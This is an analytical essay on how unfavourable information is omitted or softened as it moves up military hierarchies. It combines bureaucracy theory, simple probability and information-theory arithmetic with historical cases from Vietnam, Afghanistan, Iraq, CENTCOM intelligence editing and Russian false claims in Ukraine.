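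From the average alone, the corps commander could not distinguish this division from one in which all ten battalions stood at 83, though this one may be about to lose part of its line and the other is in good order. If the weak battalion fell from 20 to zero, the division would still average 81 and stay green.

The average is still the better guide when units can share what they have. If the rating measures fuel, and trucks can move it between battalions within hours, the division's total matters more than whether one battalion has run out. Sharing doesn't help much when each battalion has to hold its own stretch of ground, because an enemy needs only one gap, and nine strong battalions elsewhere may be too far away to close it.

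A worst-unit rule catches that gap but raises many false alarms. The battalion at 20 may be resting behind the lines after heavy losses, with no task for a week. Large formations also nearly always have a unit in trouble. If each of ten battalions independently had a 10 percent chance of being red on a given day, the division would be red on about 65 percent of days. Commanders would soon stop paying attention to the color. The division would also be red whether one battalion had collapsed or all ten had.

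Tufte's complaint that red, yellow and green ratings strip out the numbers applies to both rules. In comments on a leaked US military slide about civil conflict in Iraq, Tufte pointed to a green dot, meaning "routine", beside a line about spontaneous mass violence. Tufte recommended giving the figures first and adding the color as a separate judgment.

A division could report the ten battalions as "nine green, one red: 2nd Battalion, holding the bridge". That one line shows corps how widespread the trouble is and where to look. But with several divisions reporting, corps may have dozens of battalions to follow, several of them red on any day, and its staff would again have to choose which red ones to show the commander.

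## How small changes add up over several levels

A battalion staff that drops one unfavorable fact in five, or rates a company five points too high, does little harm on its own. But brigade works from the altered report and may alter it again, and division may do the same. In the 1960s several scholars worked out how such small changes add up. They wrote about government agencies and firms, so anyone who applies their arithmetic to a military chain of command has to assume how much each level changes the report.

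### Tullock, Downs and Williamson

Gordon Tullock, a pioneer of the economic study of politics, drew on nine years in the US Foreign Service to write *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). In it, he compared reporting in a bureaucracy to "whispering down the lane", the children's game also called telephone. His central claim, as quoted by Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson for Econlib, is that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. "Bridge closed" is easier to repeat correctly than "Should take trucks, but one pier is cracked and we couldn't see the far side".

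Random garbling, as in a children's game, could make a report gloomier as easily as brighter. But Tullock also thought that people in government advance mainly by pleasing their superiors, as Coyne explains in *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction*. Tullock proposed letting people lower down make more of the decisions, so that messages don't have to travel as far, and checking subordinates' work at random. Coyne, who applied the analysis to the US occupation of Iraq, notes that people who decide more for themselves may also pursue goals that headquarters does not share.

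Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, was more definite about the direction. Downs argued that officials inevitably distort what they pass to superiors and subordinates, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate with each added level instead of correcting themselves. The people at the top may then get an "overly optimistic" picture that reflects their own preconceptions and policy wishes too closely. The theory explicitly covers armies. But the paper condenses a book of about 180,000 words into a short list of hypotheses, without giving arguments or data for them.

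*Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967) describes superiors who correct for the bias they expect, which Downs called counterbiasing. Discounting is the same correction applied to the optimism expected from a particular sender. Distortion does not depend on anyone's ambition. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) paraphrases the book as saying that a message that many officials condense in turn will end up very different in quality from the original.

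Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, put the accumulation into a formula. Williamson started from a remark by the economist Kenneth Boulding that the heads of large, authoritarian organizations are likely to be operating "in purely imaginary worlds", and wanted to know whether this limits how big a firm can grow. Control, in Williamson's sense, is the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. Call it α, a number between 0 and 1. If every link in the hierarchy has the same α, a firm with n levels keeps this share of the top manager's intentions:

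A = α^(n−1)

*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example with two links. If 90 percent of instructions pass the first link intact and 95 percent of those pass the second, 85.5 percent reach the worker intact (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855).

Under this formula, a firm might stop growing because an extra level eventually costs more than it earns. If each manager supervises ten people and α is 0.8, another level multiplies the workforce by ten and the wage bill by about ten, but the useful work by only eight.

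The multiplication in Williamson's model carries over to bad news in armies, although the model is about control in firms. Its formula covers orders going down as well as information coming up, and the loss occurs even if subordinates want exactly what their superiors want. Unlike a firm, an army can't drop a headquarters because it no longer makes a profit. Williamson's evidence for the multiplication came from psychology. In experiments published in 1920 and 1932, Frederic Bartlett had people retell passages or copy drawings in a chain, each working from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, conclusions turned into their opposites, and a drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after eighteen copies. The participants often believed they had left out only unimportant details.

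Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn extended Williamson's static model over time. In their simulation, a boss requests information from a perfectly honest worker, gives orders based on the answer, and then requests more. Each message loses a little information, and a boss who knows less also asks less useful questions. In eight of ten runs, each covering 100 rounds of decisions, control collapsed suddenly and did not recover. This result depends on the assumption that the quality of the answers falls faster than the quality of the questions. The researchers adopted it because control varied but never collapsed when the two fell in proportion. They acknowledge that the model proves nothing, but the mechanism is plausible in a headquarters, where a commander who has read "Bridge open to trucks" has no reason to ask about the piers.

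### A platoon's report after five handoffs

A platoon is one of the small units that make up a company. Its report takes five handoffs to reach corps, because it passes to company, battalion, brigade, division and corps in turn. Suppose each handoff lets through 80 percent of the unfavorable facts that arrive there. This share is the survival rate. With a survival rate of s at each of k handoffs, the share that gets through the whole chain is

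S = s^k

which here is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent.

Softening adds up differently from omission. Suppose nobody leaves anything out, but every sender raises the platoon's rating by 5 points. The true rating is 55, which is red on the illustrative scale, where amber starts at 60 and green at 80.

| Who has the report | Unfavorable facts left, out of 100 | Rating | Color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 100 | 55 | Red |
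| Company | 80 | 60 | Amber |
| Battalion | 64 | 65 | Amber |
| Brigade | 51 | 70 | Amber |
| Division | 41 | 75 | Amber |
| Corps | 33 | 80 | Green |

The color changes only twice, from red to amber when the platoon leader adds 5 points and from amber to green when division does the same. Company, battalion and brigade also add 5 points each, but someone who sees only the colors would think they had passed the report on unchanged.

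Omission removes 20 facts at the first handoff but only 8 at the last, because fewer are left by then. The number of surviving facts shrinks exponentially, so Tullock's claim that error grows exponentially doesn't quite fit omission. Fixing any one of the five handoffs would help equally. If one let everything through, 41 facts would reach corps instead of 33. To get 80 of the 100 facts to corps, every handoff would have to pass on about 96 percent of the facts that reach it.

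The economists Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that errors grow in a straight line with the length of the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn called this illogical, because a constant percentage loss applies only to the information that is still correct. They are right about omitted facts, but a rating that goes up 5 points at each level does rise in a straight line.

The assumed rate of 80 percent may be too high. In the laboratory studies that Barndt reviewed, participants passed 63 to 77 percent of the important items one step upward, and at those rates 10 to 27 percent would remain after five steps. However, those items were not all bad news, and the rate may change from step to step. A fact that two headquarters have already judged worth keeping might be more likely to survive the third. In the relay of medical summaries by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, facts instead became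 less likely to survive with every round, though each version also had to be about half as long as the one before.

### Subtracting the expected optimism

If a corps commander knows that ratings from this chain always arrive 25 points too high, the commander can subtract 25 from the reported 80 to get the true 55. The softening does no harm as long as someone makes this correction.

Subtracting the inflation works less well near the top of the scale. Units truly at 75 and 95 are both reported as 100, because nobody can report 120, and subtracting 25 puts both at 75. Subtraction also works badly on colors. With 25 points of inflation, every platoon truly at 55 or above is reported as green, so a commander who sees only the color can't tell whether the platoon is really red, amber or green.

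Discounting also hurts officers who report honestly. If one chain starts to report accurately, a commander who still subtracts 25 will read its platoon at 55 as a platoon at 30. The officers in that chain may then have to explain a serious problem that doesn't exist, and the easiest way to avoid that is to start inflating again.

Inflation usually varies, too. Suppose each level independently adds between 0 and 10 points, with every amount equally likely. The average is still 5 points a level, so 25 is still the right amount to subtract after five levels. The variance of one level's addition is 10²/12, or about 8.3. Variances of independent amounts add up, so the variance over five levels is about 41.7. Its square root, about 6.5 points, is the standard deviation, which measures how far the corrected figure typically is from the true one.

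A reported 80 now means a true rating of about 55, and this estimate will be within 6.5 points of the truth about two times in three. If all true ratings were equally likely beforehand, the platoon has a little more than a one-in-five chance of being amber rather than red. The estimate is usable and much better than taking the green rating at face value.

But the corps staff first has to find out that the average is 25. Comparing corps's slides with division's would show only what changed at the last handoff. Tullock's random checks would show more. An officer could pick some platoons at random each week, visit them or read their original messages, and compare the ratings with those that reached corps.

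### When corps hears nothing

An omitted fact is harder to correct than a softened rating, because the reader has no entry to question and can't tell whether something was left out or there was nothing to report.

Imagine 100 platoons, of which 30 have a serious problem, and suppose no false alarms. With a survival rate of 0.8 at each of five handoffs, corps hears about roughly 10 of the 30 problems. It hears nothing about the other 20, and nothing about the 70 platoons that are fine. So 20 of the 90 silent platoons, or 22 percent, are in serious trouble. In symbols, the chance of a problem after silence is

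(0.3 × 0.67) ÷ (0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7) ≈ 0.22

where 0.67 is the chance that the chain loses the problem on the way. Before hearing anything, the corps commander should have put the chance at 30 percent. Hearing nothing lowers it only to 22.

A company commander, one handoff from the platoon, can infer much more from silence. Of the 30 problems, 24 reach the commander, so only 6 of the 76 silent platoons have one, about 8 percent. An officer who has learned at company or battalion that no news is good news may still assume so at a higher headquarters where it is no longer true.

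Corps staff who know the survival rate can work out that about 20 silent platoons are in trouble, but not which ones. A rule that every unit must report at fixed times would make a missing message stand out, but it would not help when a message arrives with the bad news left out.

### Why rewriting cannot restore a lost fact

Subtraction can undo softening but not omission, and information theory, the mathematics of communication, explains the difference. Let T be the true state of the platoon, B the report that brigade sends, and D the report that division writes from it. If division has no source about the platoon other than B, then

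I(T; B) ≥ I(T; D)

Here *I* stands for mutual information, the average amount by which a report reduces a reader's uncertainty about the truth. The formula is the data-processing inequality. It means that a reader can learn at most as much about the platoon from division's report as from brigade's, however skillfully division rewrites it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the same inequality to messages between AI agents. The limit is the same whether an officer or a language model polishes division's text.

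The loss can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. A 30 percent chance of a serious problem amounts to 0.88 bits of uncertainty. On average, reports from the platoon remove 0.58 bits of that uncertainty at company level and 0.19 bits by the time they reach corps.

Adding a constant 25 points to every score loses no information until scores reach the maximum of 100, because anyone who knows the constant can subtract it. Random inflation loses some information, and rounding to a color loses more. When brigade leaves the cracked pier out of its report, no one who relies only on that report can tell whether the bridge has one.

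The condition about sources matters as much as the inequality. If division already knows that the river will rise overnight, or sends a drone over the bridge, its report can contain more than brigade's. The economists also disagreed about this point. In Marris and Mueller's model, effective monitoring keeps errors in check, and a firm can grow forever without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn objected that no monitoring can make a copy more faithful than the original. Their objection holds for an inspector who reads only the copies, but one who goes to the bridge can correct them.

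Downs concluded in 1964 that duplicate channels and ways around the middle levels look wasteful but let the people at the top check how much the official channel distorts. The survival-rate model gives a rough estimate of their benefit. If a second, independent chain with the same losses also connected the platoon to corps, both would lose a given fact 45 percent of the time (0.67 × 0.67), so at least one would deliver it 55 percent of the time. A single line that skipped two headquarters would deliver it 51 percent of the time. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates Williamson's model with 3 to 11 levels to compare remedies, including such dual hierarchies.

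The inequality assumes a reader who can use all the information in a report, but Tran and Kiela point out that real readers may not be able to. When a single AI model handles a long or noisy text badly, a well-designed series of steps can recover more of what matters, even though each step discards something. Likewise, a corps commander with twenty minutes to read thousands of messages can learn more from well-designed summaries than from trying to read everything.

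### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The calculations assume that each level decides independently, but Webb (1969), in *Individual and Organizational Forces Influencing the Interpretation of Indicators*, gives reasons to doubt that. In a review for the Pentagon's research agency of how people misread military field data, Webb concluded that the systematic errors of individuals and of their organizations both tend to preserve old beliefs and resist new information. If corps has told everyone that the ridge will hold, brigade and division are both likely to regard a company's doubt as a false alarm. The bias can also be pessimistic. After a defeat, headquarters may go on believing that a battalion is finished when it has already recovered.

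Shared beliefs make discounting less reliable. If all five levels add the same random amount because they respond to the same pressure, the standard deviation of the total is about 14.4 points instead of 6.5. The average inflation is still 25 points, but subtracting it leaves a much larger error. A second reporting chain is also less useful if its officers attend the same briefings.

A single survival rate is also misleading because some facts are more likely than others to be passed on. Suppose half the unfavorable facts are ammunition counts that always get through and half are doubts that survive each handoff 60 percent of the time. The average survival rate at the first handoff is still 80 percent. After five handoffs, 54 percent of all the facts are left, far more than the 33 percent in the simple model, but only 8 percent of the doubts are. The absence of doubts at corps level is then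 almost no evidence that all is well, and it lowers a 30 percent chance of trouble only to 28 percent.

Research on firms supports the idea that how much is lost between levels depends on the content. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, which draws on 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments, found that control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over how people do their work showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. These findings concern control passing down a hierarchy, so they are only an analogy for reports going up, but they make it hard to defend using the same α for all content.

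The number of levels may itself change what people pass on. Reitzig and Maciejovsky describe two opposite predictions about firms. Information economists expect middle managers to send more suggestions up a taller hierarchy, so that the company does not miss a good one. Organizational psychologists expect them to send fewer, because they fear evaluation and feel they have little control. Adding a headquarters would reduce what reaches the top by more than one extra multiplication by 0.8 if the psychologists are right, and by less if the economists are.

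Some levels also add information. In another article for Econlib, Jon Murphy describes a tradeoff in which a larger organization of experts gathers more information but relays it less reliably. A brigade hears from several battalions and can notice that all of them are short of the same ammunition, which no single battalion could know. The survival-rate model leaves out this added information and includes only what the brigade drops.

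Subordinates sometimes make things look worse than they are. Stockfisch, in a RAND report on US defense management, argued that the quality of managers' information depends on the incentives of the people who produce it. A battalion that wants more trucks has a reason to exaggerate its shortage. If a commander subtracts 25 points from a rating that a subordinate has already lowered to get help, the subtraction adds to the error instead of cancelling it.

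An alarming fact may travel faster and more reliably than a mild one. If a company breaks and runs, its neighbors will report it too, so no staff can keep it quiet. Suppose such news survives each handoff 98 percent of the time, so that 90 percent of it reaches corps. A corps commander who put the chance of a collapse at 30 percent can then lower it to about 4 percent after hearing nothing. The commander can therefore take some comfort from hearing no report of a rout, but very little from hearing no report that a company doubts it can hold past noon.

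Even news of a rout moves up the chain of command only if someone is willing to pass it on. Webb quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on how governments come to be surprised. Schelling's list includes an alarm that someone disconnected because it went off too often, and a watchman who knows he will be scolded for waking a superior.

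## Where the softening happened in Vietnam, Afghanistan, Iraq and Ukraine

The survival-rate model treats every handoff alike, but in real wars some points in the chain did far more damage than others. Some reports were already wrong when they left the unit. Others were accurate until a senior headquarters or an official in the capital rewrote them. A commander trying to fix the problem can catch these later rewrites by reading the original messages, but that won't reveal a false first report.

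To tell the two apart, a historian needs at least two versions of the same report, but armies rarely publish drafts. The fullest records are American and mostly concern intelligence assessments written at high headquarters, not messages from companies in combat.

### South Vietnam, 1962 and 1963

In 1962 the United States had about 10,000 military advisers and other personnel in South Vietnam, helping the South Vietnamese army fight the Communist Viet Cong guerrillas. The US headquarters in Saigon, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), was led by General Paul Harkins and reported to a command in Honolulu and to Washington. Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* traces that reporting through declassified cables, minutes and drafts. Ford was a CIA officer who helped write one of the disputed estimates, and the CIA published his history, so the documents he quotes are stronger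 evidence than his judgments about who was right.

Ford found many instances of supervisors and field commanders overriding their subordinates' negative facts and judgments. Many reports from the intelligence staff or the embassy's political section went through the operations staff or the ambassador's office, whose own work the reports described, before reaching the intelligence agencies in Washington. Superiors urged junior officers who dissented to "get on the team" and sometimes moved them out.

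In February 1963 the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which drafted joint assessments for the whole US government, reviewed the reports it was getting from Saigon. It found that long studies opened with summaries more optimistic than the details underneath, so a reader who stopped after the summary would have missed the bad news. Information from critics of the South Vietnamese government often arrived with remarks belittling its source.

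By May, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had ordered MACV to send Washington only finished intelligence reports. Intelligence officers at the Pentagon complained that MACV's judgments were becoming "unassailable" because nobody in Washington could see the raw facts behind them.

The clearest case of a missing fact concerns South Vietnamese soldiers who robbed and brutalized villagers. A draft estimate mentioned these abuses, and General Earle Wheeler, the US Army's chief of staff, objected that neither he nor Harkins had received such reports. But George Carver, a CIA analyst, wrote in early March 1963 that military intelligence officers in Washington were hearing about the abuses from practically every returning mid-ranking officer they interviewed. He added that such observations were "seldom reflected in official correspondence from MACV".

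The advisers had the information, but it was lost before MACV's official messages left Saigon. Ford's documents don't show whether the advisers never wrote it down or someone at headquarters removed it. Better reporting would not have persuaded everyone. Major General Victor Krulak, the Pentagon's chief specialist in fighting guerrillas, did not doubt that the abuses happened, but he said that people in East Asia expected soldiers to behave that way and that young American officers were too easily shocked.

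The best-known disagreement between advisers and headquarters was over the battle of Ap Bac in early January 1963. South Vietnamese troops outnumbered the Viet Cong by between four and ten to one and had American helicopters, but failed to destroy the enemy force. Five helicopters were lost and nine damaged. The journalist Peter Arnett, whom Ford cites, recalled that Lieutenant Colonel John Paul Vann, an American adviser, called the battle "a damn shame". Harkins told reporters that the enemy was in a trap that was about to close. In March, he assured the Office of National Estimates that the South Vietnamese army was becoming more aggressive.

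Vann and Harkins were talking to the press, so their remarks show that two levels of command saw the battle differently, not that anyone altered a report between them. They also show that bad news could bypass the chain of command through the press. Ford judged the Saigon reporters more accurate than a succession of ambassadors and MACV commanders, largely because the reporters listened to frustrated junior officers. The government tried to restrict this reporting too, and a State Department cable in early 1962 advised against taking reporters on operations likely to produce "undesirable stories".

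Some of the distortion began with South Vietnamese officials, who supplied much of the information. Many of them invented it or made it sound better than it was. In December 1963 McNamara and John McCone, the director of central intelligence, both blamed the distortion on reliance on these officials. In January 1964 Michael Forrestal, a White House aide, instead blamed an "excessively mechanical" system of statistics designed in Washington, and the old problem of letting the people who run operations evaluate the results. Forrestal's account fits the record better, since Vietnamese figures cannot explain why summaries written by Americans were rosier than the studies attached to them.

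### Reports that were false from the start

A report can also be false when the sender writes it. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), a US Army War College report by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, describes an army that gave units more tasks than they could complete and tacitly encouraged them to report completing them all. According to Vandepeer's *Self-Deception and the 'Conspiracy of Optimism'* (2019), one of the report's authors met "anger and denial" from senior ranks and "no kidding" from junior ones.

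A division that passed on every one of these reports word for word would still give corps a false picture. Discounting the reports does not help much, because a commander who knows that some units are lying can't tell which. But Wong and Gerras were writing about routine requirements, and a false entry about completed training is easier to get away with than a false claim to hold a hill.

Russian officers have nevertheless made claims of that second kind. In 2024, Russian military bloggers accused commanders near Siversk, a town in eastern Ukraine, of reporting the capture of villages that Ukrainian troops still held. That November, Russian media reported that Colonel General Gennady Anashkin had lost command of Russia's southern group of forces. Bloggers connected this to the false reports, but official sources quoted in the Russian press called it a planned rotation, so the reason for his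 removal is less certain than the removal itself.

In November 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, told President Vladimir Putin that Russian forces had taken Kupiansk, a town in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. Three weeks later President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine appeared in a video filmed at the town's entrance. Outsiders cannot tell where the claim began without the internal Russian reports. A battalion may have exaggerated its progress, or senior officers may have announced a success they knew was incomplete.

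### How one estimate grew more hopeful in 1963

The changes to the 1963 estimate on South Vietnam are much easier to follow, because both the draft and the final version survive. A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, written for the president and other senior officials. In September 1962 the staff of the Office of National Estimates persuaded its reluctant board to begin the one on South Vietnam. The staff's first drafts were bleak, and the board softened them somewhat. Representatives of the other agencies then approved a text, which only the State Department found too pessimistic.

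That text, finished in late February 1963, still described "very great weaknesses", including poor morale, a lack of firm leadership at every level and Communist penetration of the South Vietnamese army.

On February 27 McCone sent the estimate back. In front of a room full of intelligence officials, he complained that it contradicted "the people who know Vietnam best" and told the office to consult them. They included Harkins, Wheeler, Krulak, Forrestal and the American ambassador in Saigon, several of whom were running or overseeing the programs that the estimate assessed. They found it far too gloomy and particularly disliked its criticism of the South Vietnamese army. The staff objected to the revisions, but the board gave in.

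The final version, dated April 17, opened with the statement that "Communist progress has been blunted" and that the situation was improving. Three weeks later, riots against the government broke out in Hue. By November, plotters had overthrown and murdered President Ngo Dinh Diem. McCone apologized to the head of the office and promised not to repeat the mistake.

In June 1962 McCone had told McNamara that he did not expect the American effort in Vietnam to succeed in the long run. Ford suggests several reasons why he became more optimistic. In September 1962 the same office had judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba, and the White House was still criticizing McCone for that error. He was also close to Krulak and to former President Eisenhower, who both believed that the war was going well. These are Ford's inferences, but they suggest that McCone had a motive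 other than hiding the truth. He had good reason to seek a second opinion after his analysts had badly misled him, but he made the mistake of asking people who would be judging their own work.

McCone later told President Kennedy that the revised estimate had "indicated we could win", and the Pentagon's secret history of the war concluded that the estimators had been wrong and, worse, influential. Another CIA historian speculated that the original judgments might have given policymakers serious second thoughts. Ford, who had helped write those judgments, thought this was overstated.

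### The ceiling of 300,000

By 1967 American forces were trying to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so the estimate of enemy strength had become a measure of success. In May, MACV put the total in South Vietnam at 292,000. The CIA told a senior State Department official that the real figure was probably around 500,000 and might be higher.

Most of the gap came from irregulars, the part-time guerrillas and village militia. MACV had long counted 100,000 to 120,000 of them. George Allen, a CIA analyst, recognized this figure as the rough guess his own team had made in Saigon in early 1962. It had passed from report to report for five years while the war grew.

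Documents and later testimony show that MACV's leaders kept the total down. According to Allen, Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the MACV section that counted the enemy, said in July 1967 that he personally agreed with the 500,000 figure but could not accept it. "Our hands are tied; this is a command position," he told Allen. Carver, now the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, took a team to Saigon in September to settle the count. He cabled that General William Westmoreland, who had succeeded Harkins, had apparently given "instruction tantamount to direct order" that the total must stay below 300,000. Robert Komer, who ran the program to win over the countryside, told Carver that counting the irregulars would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000".

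Carver gave way within days. The two sides agreed on 249,000 troops, listed 85,000 political workers separately and gave no number for the irregulars. Participants disagree about whether Richard Helms, by then the CIA director, ordered him to settle. Helms said in 1992 that he did not remember sending such a cable, but that he had wanted an agreed figure and had not much cared what it was.

The special estimate published in November went lower still, to between 188,000 and 208,000 regulars and guerrillas. The previous year's estimate had given 285,000 to 305,000. A hurried reader would conclude that the enemy had lost about a third of its strength, but the estimate had also changed what it counted. The text explained this change and added that total enemy strength was "of course considerably greater". But that explanation was deep in the discussion, while the smaller number was in the conclusions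 at the front.

The case for leaving the irregulars out had some merit. Many were part-time villagers, nobody could count them well, and adding them to regular soldiers mixed very different kinds of fighter. The CIA's own head of intelligence analysis called the evidence for the higher total "spongy". Carver later argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the Tet Offensive, its nationwide attack in early 1968, proved the agreed numbers roughly right. But Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended MACV's total in Saigon, admitted to Allen years later that he had never believed it. Some officials may have accepted the number because of the disagreement over definitions, but that does not explain why officers defended a total they thought was false.

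The CIA also softened one warning about Tet by telling the White House not to put much faith in it, though it left the text unchanged. On December 8, 1967, the agency's Saigon station reported that captured documents called for all-out attacks across South Vietnam and that the war was probably nearing a turning point. A week later Carver wrote to Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, that the station's study "should not be read as the considered view of this Agency".

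### Afghanistan, and the British in Iraq

Two research organizations that work for the US military found later examples of reports being rewritten near the top of the chain of command. Vandepeer reports that a CNA study of military assessments concluded that commanders' reports to policymakers often expressed optimism that was absent from the assessments compiled from below, or even contradicted them. A RAND study of Afghanistan and Iraq found that senior leaders emphasized the positive parts of reports, whether or not the optimism was justified. Bad news had thus passed through most of the chain and was lost when commanders reported to the government.

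Bad news is easier to soften in an insurgency, because there is no front line to draw on a map. A rise in attacks can mean the insurgents are gaining strength or that troops are pushing into their territory. In 2017 General John Nicholson, the commander in Afghanistan, said the United States and its Afghan allies had "turned the corner", as his predecessors had said. His claim could have been an honest reading of the evidence, because there were so few agreed measures of success.

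Headquarters can also stop measuring something that is going badly. In 2019 the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American watchdog, reported that the US-led command had stopped assessing how many districts the Afghan government controlled. The command said the assessments did little to help it make decisions. Whatever the motive, the public and Congress lost a figure that had shown the government's control declining.

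The United Kingdom's Iraq Inquiry, published in 2016, criticized British leaders for preferring the most positive interpretation of events in southern Iraq. When attacks increased in late 2003 and early 2004, the leaders treated them as isolated incidents instead of signs of an insurgency. They were hoping to hand over security to Iraqi forces and reduce the number of troops. They had received reports of individual attacks but had not recognized the pattern. When the prime minister and the chief of the defense staff visited Iraq, they found conditions very different from those reported.

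### What two inquiries found at Central Command

In June 2014 the Islamic State group captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, and in August American aircraft began bombing the group in support of Iraqi forces. US Central Command (CENTCOM) ran the campaign. Besides reporting on the enemy as usual, its intelligence analysts had to report on the Iraqi forces that CENTCOM was training, so they were in effect evaluating their own commander's work.

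Analysts' drafts went through supervisors to the leaders of the intelligence directorate, Major General Steven Grove and his deputy, Gregory Ryckman. The drafts then went to the commander, General Lloyd Austin. In May 2015 an analyst filed a complaint that the directorate's leaders were changing drafts to make the campaign look more successful. All of the alleged changes took place inside one headquarters.

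DoD Office of Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) describes how an editor changed "flee" to "leave" and "slow progress" to "deliberate progress". Where a draft said that Iraqi forces were losing control of a city, the final version said that they "ceded the severely damaged city center and repositioned troops in nearby neighborhoods". The leaders said that they wanted standard military terms and less emotional language, which is a reasonable aim, and troops do sometimes reposition. But changing "flee" to "leave" softened the report whatever the editor intended, because readers could no longer tell that the soldiers had run away.

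By then a smaller inquiry, the House Joint Task Force (2016), had reported. It consisted of three Republican members of Congress. It interviewed ten people, spoke to the original complainant by phone and did not get all the documents it asked for. It described its findings as interim. By comparison, the Inspector General's office interviewed 120 witnesses and searched millions of files and emails.

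| Question | House Joint Task Force, August 2016 | DoD Office of Inspector General, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Did leaders falsify intelligence? | Made no finding | Did not substantiate it |
| Did they intend to distort it? | Made no finding; analysts disagreed about motives | Did not substantiate it; found no misconduct |
| Were the reports too optimistic? | Yes: more so than many senior analysts and other agencies, and typically more than events warranted | Found no systematic distortion; some outside officials thought the reports rosier than their own, but not unreasonable |
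| Did leaders suppress or delay reports? | Found that senior leaders' involvement sometimes caused delays | Did not substantiate suppression, or delay for improper purposes |
| Did analysts have grounds for their suspicions? | Yes; cited a survey in which 40 percent had experienced an attempt to distort or suppress intelligence | Found "some basis" for them, and that some analysts censored themselves |

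These findings conflict less than they appeared to in the headlines, because the task force was mainly describing the result, while the Inspector General's office was mainly looking for intent or a systematic pattern. A headquarters can produce overly hopeful reports without anyone planning to. They disagree mainly about how far the optimism went. The task force called it consistent across four military campaigns, while the Inspector General's witnesses were divided. One intelligence official placed CENTCOM's assessments at the "most aspirational side of the spectrum", but still within the feasible range.

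Each side quoted the part of the report that suited it. CENTCOM (2017) said the allegations were "unsubstantiated". House committee chairmen, quoted in Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Clears CENTCOM Intel Officers of 'Cooking the Books'* (2017), said the report confirmed "numerous problems". According to International Business Times, Democrats had said after the 2016 inquiry that it was unclear whether leaders had pressured analysts.

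### Counting the edits

The Inspector General's office also compared first drafts with final versions, which is rarely done. It drew a random sample of 140 intelligence products and found both versions of 137. Seventy had no significant changes. The other 67 had 223, of which 60 affected the tone.

Of the edits about Islamic State, 30 made the group look weaker, as the analysts had complained, and 15 made it look stronger. Seven edits made the Iraqi forces look stronger and eight made them look weaker. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 90 percent confidence level the investigators had chosen.

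If each of the 45 edits about Islamic State were an independent coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 15 would happen about 4 percent of the time. But the edits came from at most 32 documents, and edits in the same document may share an editor and a reason, so they are weaker evidence than 45 independent edits would be. The tone of whole documents also shifted in the opposite direction, with nine becoming more favorable to Islamic State and five less favorable, a difference that the investigators did find significant. The sample therefore doesn't prove a slant, though a modest one remains possible.

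It says even less about who was responsible. Although investigators had access to millions of files, they could identify the editor or the level of review for only nine of the 32 documents with changes in tone. They traced eight of the nine to Grove, Ryckman or the senior civilian under them. They could establish the reason for an edit in just one document.

Comparing drafts also misses anything that analysts never wrote. The Inspector General's office concluded that some analysts stopped submitting assessments they thought would contradict their leaders. One division leader explained that "you're going to get lit up by a three-star" only so many times before you look for a less inflammatory way to state the facts. If analysts softened their own drafts, the editors had less to change, and comparing the sampled drafts would show less softening than took place.

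A rule requiring confirmation kept some intelligence out of assessments. Ryckman wrote on one slide that analysts should "NEVER" include comments on certain actions by Iraqi forces without confirmation from the headquarters in Iraq. He later changed this to "VERY SELDOM". The Inspector General's office found that unconfirmed intelligence was sometimes left out when it could have been included with a warning. Asking for confirmation is good practice, but the operators asked to confirm bad news about Iraqi units were often the ones training them. None of the task force's witnesses could recall reports from these operators ever making an assessment more pessimistic.

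The intelligence changed again after it left the directorate. In early 2015 Austin told Congress that Islamic State was in a "defensive crouch". Leaders of his intelligence directorate told the task force that this did not match their best assessment at the time. Islamic State captured the city of Ramadi that May.

### Lost information and unwelcome information

In several of these cases the bad news reached the people in charge, but they did not believe it or did not want to act on it. In September 1963 Krulak and the diplomat Joseph Mendenhall reported to Kennedy on the same trip to Vietnam. Krulak said the war was going impressively well, and Mendenhall was far gloomier. "You two did visit the same country, didn't you?" Kennedy asked. Vandepeer gives an older example from Korea, where in 1950 General Douglas MacArthur disregarded repeated warnings that China would enter the war, and evidence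 that its troops were already there.

Optimism was often sincere, too. The South Vietnamese army made some progress in 1962, thanks to new weapons and American helicopters. Chester Cooper, a CIA officer whom McCone sent to Saigon, thought the government could probably defeat the Viet Cong within about three years, and only later changed his mind. Ford writes in *Unpopular Pessimism* that the CIA was divided. Its analysts in Washington were mostly doubtful, but some officers running its operations enthusiastically shared the White House's view.

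The table separates information that decision-makers lacked from information that they had but did not want.

| Case | Where the report changed | Did decision-makers have the bad news anyway? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of villagers, Vietnam, 1963 | Between US advisers and MACV's official messages | Wheeler said not, until the draft estimate | Lost |
| Estimate on South Vietnam, 1963 | At the estimates board, then on McCone's orders | McCone and the senior critics had read the draft | Unwelcome |
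| Enemy strength, Vietnam, 1967 | At MACV, then in the agreement with the CIA | Yes, senior officials knew of the higher figures | Unwelcome |
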